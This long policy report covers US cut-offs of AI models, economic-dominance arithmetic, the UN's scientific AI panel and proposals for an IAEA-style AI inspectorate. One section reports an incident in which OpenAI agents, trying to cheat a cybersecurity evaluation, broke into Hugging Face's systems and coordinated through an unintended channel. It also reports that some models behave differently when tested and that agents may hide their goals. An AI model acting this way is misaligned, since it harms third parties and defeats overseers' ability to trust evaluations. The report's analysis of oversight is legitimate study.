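A threat to cut off a model is less credible if carrying it out would also cut off the threatening country's own citizens. But on 26 June the US government took a more selective approach, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. With such a list, the government could approve one country's banks and leave out another's without affecting American users.

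Better identity checks would have the same result. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* treats the shutdown as a failure of verification, since a targeted order became a blanket one. Anthropic could have kept most of its customers online if it had known which were foreign. The foreign ban would then have been much easier for the United States to maintain, because a government can keep up pressure for longer when its own businesses are not complaining. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warned that such cut-offs were becoming normal practice.

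### From an AI lead to economic dominance

Controls like these can hurt another country without making the country that imposes them economically dominant. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, considers whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. The group calls its argument speculative.

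Some arithmetic shows what dominance would require. Let *s* be one country's share of world output, so that *s*/(1−*s*) is its output divided by everyone else's. If both economies grow at constant rates, this ratio grows at the difference between the rates:

s/(1−s) = s₀/(1−s₀) × exp(Δg·t)

Here *s₀* is the starting share, *Δg* is the gap in annual growth rates and *t* is the number of years. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is one to three. At 90% the ratio would be nine to one, which is 27 times as high. Reaching 90% would take a number of years equal to the natural logarithm of 27, about 3.3, divided by *Δg*.

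| Growth gap | From 25% to 50% | From 25% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 73 years | 220 years |
| 10 points | 11 years | 33 years |
| 30 points | 3.7 years | 11 years |
| 66 points | 1.7 years | 5 years |

The smallest gap corresponds to a mainstream forecast by Goldman Sachs, which estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. Even if no other country benefited, ten years of this would only raise the US share from 25% to about 28%. A gap of 10 points for 33 years would exceed what China achieved during its long boom, when it grew by nearly 10% a year and rich countries grew by 2% or 3%.

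The larger gaps require AI that can replace most human work, both mental and physical. Forethought argues that such an economy can turn output into more labour by building computers and robots, which then produce more output. It guesses that physical capital might double about once a year soon after AI reaches this level. If the leader's whole economy grew that fast while the rest of the world grew by 3%, the gap would be about 66 points. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate that much.

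Forethought's own model is more extreme than a constant gap. Under it, an economy's growth rate rises with its size, so a country with three times the output grows three times as fast, and an early lead would widen by itself. But if the other countries trade freely with one another, they behave like a single larger economy. A United States with 25% of world output would fall further behind a bloc with 75%, and Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else on its own.

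The paper suggests that the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's relative output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the same rise would take the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's from one to three to eight to three, or about 73% of the total. Britain's rise is a precedent, but Britain was a small economy when it started. An eightfold rise is harder for a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output, because other countries have to fall much further behind. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc could try this sooner than the United States alone.

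### Diffusion, substitutes and retaliation

The growth gap lasts only as long as other countries cannot copy the leader's technology, and Forethought considers this the most serious difficulty. China and Japan both grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting inventions that others had paid to develop. When an AI company sells access to its model, competitors can train their own models on its answers. They can also buy robots and take them apart to copy the design.

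If others copy the leader after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage stops growing. Suppose AI raises the leader's growth by 30 percentage points and everyone else gets the same increase three months later. The leader's share would rise from 25% to only about 26%. With a two-year delay it would reach 38%, and reaching 90% would take an 11-year delay. If AI raised growth by 66 points instead, a two-year delay would bring the leader's share to about 56%, past Forethought's threshold.

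The delay has been short for models themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That average may have changed since, and the gap is larger on some tasks. But Kimi K2.7's performance on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report is a more recent example of how little capability a ban on one closed model can withhold.

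A country whose models are three months behind can be further behind economically, because it still needs chips and electricity to run those models for millions of workers, and factories if it wants robots. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so controls on chips can slow other countries even when the models are free. Companies may also stop publishing weights as their models become more valuable or more dangerous. Even so, other countries seem unlikely to fall 11 years behind if they can use open-weight models.

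American companies would probably spread the technology themselves. Forethought imagines several of them competing to sell AI labour to German manufacturers, which already have factories and workers. The new machines would be in Germany, and the competition would let German companies keep much of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Forethought therefore thinks one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, most likely by a coalition that extended today's chip controls.

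A country that loses access to a supply can also look for a substitute, though this often takes years. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in other sources and reduced China's share of its imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so, which is still a serious dependence. Replacing advanced chips may take longer, because a country would have to reproduce the work of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Each cut-off gives governments and investors another reason to fund substitutes, so a state weakens its leverage by using it. A very fast AI transition would favour the leader, because the contest might be over before substitutes were ready.

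Other countries can retaliate in the meantime. China's rare-earth controls helped it regain access to the H20 chip within a few months, even though the United States was well ahead in computing power. No country makes everything an advanced economy needs, and Forethought imagines that a complete break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. It argues that a leader growing very fast might accept this loss, since it would recover quickly and could use the threat of a break to get better terms. But voters would feel the loss before the recovery, and Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses. A rival that expected to become economically irrelevant would have strong reasons to consider them.

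A coalition of the United States and its allies would have fewer of these problems, since it would include ASML and TSMC and start with more than half of world output. But its members would need to trust Washington not to shut them out later, and the June order applied the same terms to British and French users of Fable as to Russian ones.

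## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN already monitors AI, but only by reviewing other people's findings. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts, which released its first report on AI on 1 July. A reporter at the launch asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. According to the UN transcript, co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

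### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups. Each year the panel must write a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and it can add shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a rule's probable effects but may not tell governments to adopt it.

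The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 members, considering expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations. The General Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The first 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

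The resolution does not let the panel demand data from companies or governments, inspect data centres or recommend binding rules. Members may consult outside experts informally, but those experts decide what to share.

The panel and the Dialogue are also limited to the "non-military domain". This excludes two of the main cases described earlier, since Unit 8200 is a military agency and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about defence work. Chinese police forces' use of DeepSeek appears to fall within the mandate, but the panel would have to rely on public police announcements and the researchers who collected them.

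### The American objection

The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote, but it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations meeting record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

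WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. It said the bloc wanted international frameworks that guaranteed developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

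Lovelace's objection is weak as a criticism of the panel alone, because the panel cannot dictate anything. It is more reasonable as a worry about what could follow. The same resolution calls for governments to work towards "common understandings" on AI governance, and an official body of evidence could make it harder for the United States to reject rules later. The United States would also have the most to lose from such rules, because it has most of the world's AI compute. China risked little by voting yes, since the panel has no right to examine how Chinese agencies use AI.

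### How the panel wrote its first report

The members first met in March 2026. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. They worked from published material, and their bibliography has 386 entries. The United Nations published the preliminary report in July. It represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to agree with every point. Ressa described it as the minimum that everyone could accept, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

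The report shows some signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives the starting year as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. The bibliography also lists the *International AI Safety Report* twice. The panel relies on that report, whose lead author is Bengio, for several of its main claims about weak safeguards, so the same warning in both reports does not amount to two independent findings.

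The panel has a small staff and uncertain funding. The resolution required the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, donated to the first report, and the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without them. The secretariat lists 21 people, including nine rapporteurs, three people who helped with drafting and editing, and three who handled communications. Most of the rapporteurs came from UN agencies and offices such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN human rights office.

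To protect the panel's independence, the three drafting staff answer to its members on content, and the members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the panel depends on donors who could stop paying, and the UN has little money to replace their contributions. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their dues in full or on time. A secretariat of this size can help 40 part-time experts review research, but it could not investigate how 193 governments use AI.

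### What the report found

The panel deals with surveillance in only a few sentences. It finds that AI has expanded the capacity of governments and businesses for "population-scale monitoring and societal control", and that AI's need for data gives organisations a reason to collect and keep more of it. It also warns that people often cannot challenge automated decisions because they cannot find out how the system reached them.

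These passages name no governments, agencies or surveillance products. In discussing elections, the panel also describes fake recordings of "a sitting Head of State" without naming the leader or the country. It is much more specific about companies, and devotes a box to the software flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos discovered. The report therefore supports the claim that mass surveillance has become easier, but does not identify the states doing it.

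Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made inside those companies. The three largest suppliers reportedly hold over 60% of the world market in cloud services, in a type of memory that AI chips need, and in access to hosted models. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel warns that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The market figures are good evidence that a few companies and countries dominate AI, but the political consequences are more of an inference, and the panel mostly presents them as risks.

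The panel's main complaint about safeguards is that companies largely design the tests of their own models. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so even an honest company can get misleading results. Researchers could look for hidden behaviour in a model's internal workings, but outsiders would need much deeper access to closed models than they usually have. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that they rarely include ways to measure whether they work.

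It also discusses monitoring models after release. Developers could publish anonymised statistics on what people use their models for, which might reveal that a model was being used heavily for profiling, though perhaps not for whom. But such statistics have no common standard and would miss most use of open-weight models. The panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

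### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. The week before, Ressa told reporters that the panel would hand its evidence to governments there and that "the prescribing happens next week". The resolution, however, describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussion. The only outcome it requires from the Geneva meeting is a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate and which does not commit them to anything.

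Negotiation is meant to begin with the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas". The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which governments first promised to create the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

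The review will take place in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. Governments that dislike the panel's findings will therefore have a chance to change its mandate or close it before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data (Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). The panel assessed the incident in its first thematic brief, released about two months later, on 21 September. It published the brief unedited so that it would be ready for the world leaders' annual meeting in New York.

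The agents had been trying to cheat on an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents. The panel found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response to the breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson in its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but says that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can control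 more capable agents.

Two months is fast for a UN body, but the panel's first case was unusually easy because OpenAI, the company responsible, had made the incident public. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the panel could not have demanded its records. Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel, but they are free to decline. An interior ministry that uses a model to profile its critics is unlikely to be as open as OpenAI was.

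Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question why the panel chose this incident. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the model, which draws attention away from the company's legal liability. They also criticise the panel's lack of transparency. Their criticism of the brief is partly fair, because the panel reported OpenAI's security failures but gave more weight to the agents' behaviour.

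Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint about the preliminary report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He objects that the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who develop and train them. The report does discuss companies' decisions elsewhere, so the omission is not as complete as his title suggests. It would matter more in an assessment of state surveillance, where somebody has to identify the officials who chose the system and acted on its results. The panel's published list of possible briefs includes the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets but not state surveillance, although the panel can add topics.

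### Comparison with the climate panel

Journalists and diplomats often compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Both review existing research, and neither can carry out inspections. The main difference is that government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings do not need approval from the UN or its members.

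Bengio said people who had seen the IPCC's process advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. He said evidence gets distorted when it is mixed with what governments want, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. Governments do not approve the AI panel's report, so China cannot delete a sentence about surveillance and the United States cannot delete one about its share of compute. But governments also have less reason to accept the findings. A government that has approved an IPCC summary will find it awkward to dispute the science later, whereas the United States has not endorsed any part of the AI panel's report. Independence has not made the panel bold so far, since its members avoided naming governments even though no delegates were in the room.

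The AI panel also has worse access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere with their own instruments and satellites, so no government can hide a rise in global temperature. Much of the equivalent evidence about AI is on the servers of companies and government agencies. Ressa said developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what those developers choose to share. She wanted official statisticians and independent evaluators to have access that protects users' privacy. Such access would help measure AI's effects on jobs, but a security service would probably insist on an exemption.

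The AI panel works much faster than the IPCC. The IPCC's last full assessment took more than seven years, from 2015 to 2023, and its special report on 1.5°C of warming took nearly three. The AI panel published a report within five months of its appointment. Even that was too slow to cover the American order of 12 June that cut foreigners off from Fable 5, one of the clearest examples of the dependence the panel warns about. The report's figures stop in May.

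### Does the UN's approach entrench concentration?

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN is reinforcing the concentration of AI that its own panel warns about. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also promotes the rapid spread of AI to poorer countries. This would require private investment and technical help, much of it from the same companies. Even a data centre built by a local firm may use Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. McNeil has the same worry about a proposed Global Fund on AI, which the panel says may help countries pool resources. If technology companies contribute computing power and models to the fund, the countries it helps could become more dependent on them.

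The panel could answer that it recognises this danger, since it warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over them. It also sees an advantage in open-weight models, which let a country keep sensitive data at home. McNeil also criticises the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend any reforms.

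However, the panel is less reserved about some policies than others. It discusses at some length how countries can attract private investment but says little about breaking up dominant companies or limiting their power. McNeil is right that this reflects a political choice. How much harm it does will depend on what the money buys. A fund that paid for subscriptions to American models would leave more countries exposed to another cut-off like the one in June, while paying for chips and for engineers who can run open-weight models would reduce that exposure.

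A broader defence of the UN's approach is that governments need shared evidence before they can agree on rules. Guterres said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the report that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". Ressa told reporters that the report is usable in both Washington and Beijing because it avoids recommendations. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining climate science without success. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political task to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists could still campaign for policies outside the panel.

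The history of climate policy gives some support to both. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. The convention, not the IPCC, obliges countries to report their emissions. But governments did not agree on binding targets for rich countries until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. If AI followed the same timetable, the first binding limits would come in 2033.

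The panel warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Waiting for evidence is therefore a poor reason for governments to delay their negotiations, though the need for it does justify keeping scientists from writing the rules. Guterres told governments not to wait, and 22 countries called for an independent supervisory body on the day the Hugging Face brief came out.

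## An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

The UN's scientific panel depends on what companies and governments choose to publish. An agency with inspectors could check some of that information itself. The usual model is the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, but people who call for an "IAEA for AI" propose very different bodies, several of which would have no authority over the kinds of state surveillance described earlier.

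### What the proposals would create

The idea became prominent in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues. They wanted an international authority over AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits and limit how widely a company could deploy a model. It would not supervise the models of the time or decide questions that they thought countries should settle themselves, such as what an AI may say. Such an agency would probably ignore a police force that uses DeepSeek to analyse suspects' movements.

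Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it", according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). A month later, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, ICAO sets aviation standards and audits governments, and the IPCC reviews research.

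He then appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its interim report, published in December 2023, suggested that the UN might collect reports of AI incidents roughly as the IAEA does for nuclear incidents. Experts discussed the idea at a London workshop, summarised in the Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024). They found it unclear what would count as an AI incident, since a self-driving car crash might equally be a matter for transport regulators, and they expected national sovereignty to make common standards hard to enforce. The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend an agency for the time being. It proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which the UN has since created. It also said that governments might need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became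 more serious and more concentrated.

Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, wants a much more powerful body, the International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA). He prefers "data-based systems" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks machines lack the intelligence the usual term implies. His appendix, *The 30 IDA-Principles*, would let IDA permit or forbid research projects and decide which products reach the market. Its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data". If a government ignored its instructions, IDA could call for the system to be disconnected and fine the government a percentage of its annual budget.

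Of the proposals, IDA addresses state surveillance most directly, because its principles forbid both social scoring and surveillance that violates human rights. But its strongest powers have no equivalent at the IAEA, which does not license reactors or fine governments and can inspect only where an agreement allows it. A government that spies on its critics would have little reason to give IDA more access than the IAEA gets. Everyone planning a research project on data-based systems would also have to apply to IDA first, which would give it a very large workload. Kirchschläger proposes that software assess the applications before people make the final decision.

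Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separate the jobs that other proposals combine, and sort them into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would seek scientific agreement on opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced models.
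- An AI Safety Project would supply leading researchers with compute and models for safety work.

The UN panel now does roughly the Commission's job, and Bengio, one of the paper's authors, co-chairs the panel. Other authors worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the Governance Organization would have supervised.

Only the Governance Organization resembles the IAEA. Ho and colleagues think it could monitor states lightly, by asking them to report on themselves, or intrusively, by finding and inspecting large data centres. They warn that governments will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring, and that rules may be out of date by the time a large group of states has negotiated them.

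The Collaborative would do more about economic coercion. One of its precedents is the IAEA's fuel bank, a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel because of a political dispute or other disruption. An international reserve of compute and open-weight models could help a country in the position of Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. However, the host could still switch off the machines, and the chips would come from the same few companies.

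*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the supervision of companies mostly to national regulators. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulator applied agreed minimum standards, and certify the countries whose regulators did. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to adopt these bans to obtain its own certificate. This requirement is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, that each state would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. A state that did so could lose its own access to members' markets.

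Threatening to withhold chips until countries change their rules would probably work on smaller countries, but many of them already resent similar economic pressure. The threat also comes close to the EU's definition of coercion and resembles the diffusion rule that the United States dropped in 2025. An internationally agreed standard, with a fair hearing before a country lost its certificate, would be easier to defend than terms set by the United States, though the states that control the supply of chips would still have the most say.

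Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for their militaries or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take longer. Unit 8200's language model would therefore be out of scope. A commercial model that an intelligence agency buys is harder to classify, because their definition refers to who builds a system but they also say the distinction depends on how it is used.

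A more recent proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would also build on national regulators. It would give an International AI Agency the IAEA's three main tasks of setting standards, inspecting, and sharing the technology's benefits. In time, governments could let the agency's auditors into data centres to run their own tests.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

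Governments took half a century to build the present system of nuclear inspection. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender the veto. President Eisenhower suggested a more modest agency in 1953, and the IAEA came into being in 1957. Its job was to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for weapons.

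At first the agency inspected only the plants and materials that states agreed to submit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had visited regularly to check declared material. The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

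The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept these inspections, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. The same exemption would badly weaken an AI agency, because inspectors could not insist on seeing the American and Chinese clusters that hold most of the world's AI compute. Other countries accepted unequal treatment in the NPT partly because they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. They would presumably want something comparable for AI.

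### How nuclear safeguards work

A state with a full safeguards agreement must declare its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities. The operator of each facility then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and the state reports them to the IAEA. At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures what is there and calculates the difference:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

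Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If it has only 104 kg, the IAEA has to find out whether the 6 kg difference is a measurement error or someone took the material. A gap of that size would be serious, because the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

IAEA inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material by counting containers, weighing material and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. For material that could go into a bomb with little further processing, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

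These checks can miss a plant that the state never declared. To help find such plants, the Additional Protocol requires states to report on related activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more locations with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The state may conceal commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 states have such a protocol in force.

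About once a year, IAEA analysts compare what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and information from public sources and other governments. If the evidence suggests a breach, the matter goes to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, with no veto, and must then report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can suspend its assistance to the state, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

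In recent years the IAEA has carried out about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year, covering more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its regular budget for safeguards is roughly €160 million a year, which is probably less than the cost of developing one leading AI model from scratch. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AI inspectorate, although the inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

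### Which tools would work for AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She takes no position on whether the world needs an AI agency. The table shows the three tools she discusses in detail and her ratings of their feasibility. The last column applies each tool to the surveillance cases described earlier.

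| Nuclear tool | Version for AI | Rating | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Announcements, research, leaks and chip shipments | High | Chinese police announcements and tenders, but not Unit 8200's archive before the leak |
| Voluntary reports by states | Companies report compute use, outside audits and known misuse | Medium | ChatGPT users whom OpenAI caught, but not the Pentagon's use of Claude, which Anthropic could not see |
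| List of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, but not the phone calls on them |

The IAEA's database collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and tags them by country and facility. Analysts confirm or discard each entry, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. A research group could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission, which Krawec recommends as an early step. Ryan and colleagues have in effect already done some of this work by hand for China. Governments could respond by publishing less, but a database might make a sudden drop in publications easier to notice.

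Voluntary reporting depends on companies' goodwill. Companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could persuade them to disclose more. A security service that runs its own model has no comparable reason to disclose anything. Krawec gives the hardware list a low rating because no existing authority has the power to demand it.

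If such an agency existed, it could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips exactly, whereas they can only estimate the amount of plutonium dissolved in a tank. Model weights are much harder to account for. When somebody copies a model onto a server abroad, the original stays where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised this problem in 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

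The quantity of compute that matters also changes over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Ho and colleagues cite estimates, current when they wrote, that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed standard was falling about tenfold every two years. If that continued for four years, an agency would have to watch for projects a hundred times cheaper. Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the swab, because a data centre keeps no physical residue of the models it has trained. Krawec suggests that researchers study whether satellite images of heat could reveal a data centre's energy use. Such images could help inspectors find an undeclared site, but would not show whether it runs a chatbot for tourists or a system that reads intercepted email.

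In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote Ho and colleagues' paper, defends the nuclear comparison. He argues that AI hardware is easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, whereas nine countries already have nuclear weapons. Inspectors who knew where the chips went could keep track of the largest data centres even if models leaked. Proposed treaties to limit compute rely on the same idea.

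Such an agency would be well suited to monitoring the development of new frontier models, but less useful against surveillance. At the prices used earlier, a state could read a million people's messages for about $20,000 a day, which implies far less computing power than training a leading model requires. Brundage himself expects that inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest hundred or thousand. A ministry using a downloaded open-weight model could easily escape their notice.

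### What inspectors achieved in Iran, Syria and Russia

Iran has been a difficult case for the IAEA for more than twenty years. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, which then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran kept enriching uranium, but in 2015 it agreed to limit its programme and accept more intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

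*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how the nuclear agreement with Iran lost much of its force in 2018, when the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions. The Trump administration argued that the agreement gave Iran too much and had inadequate inspections. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly and accurately reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, but their reports did not keep the United States in the agreement. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

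In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. Brundage, writing during the bombing, observed that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to check than activity at an enrichment plant. An AI inspector would have similar trouble proving that a ministry intended to use a search tool against its critics.

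The IAEA had less success in Syria. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and inspectors who visited the following year found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused most further requests for access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a secret reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Russia and China had voted against the referral.

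Wasil's evidence on Syria comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a different body with a similar structure. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But attacks continued, and in 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the UN-backed investigators who were identifying the people responsible. OPCW members then gave the organisation that job by majority vote. Its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia continued to block stronger measures against Syria in the UN Security Council.

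In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it responded with sanctions. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in an election the year before. The OPCW later confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained a riot-control agent, but it did not say who had used it. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not officially investigate the American allegations. Any member of the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice, but none has done so, probably because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

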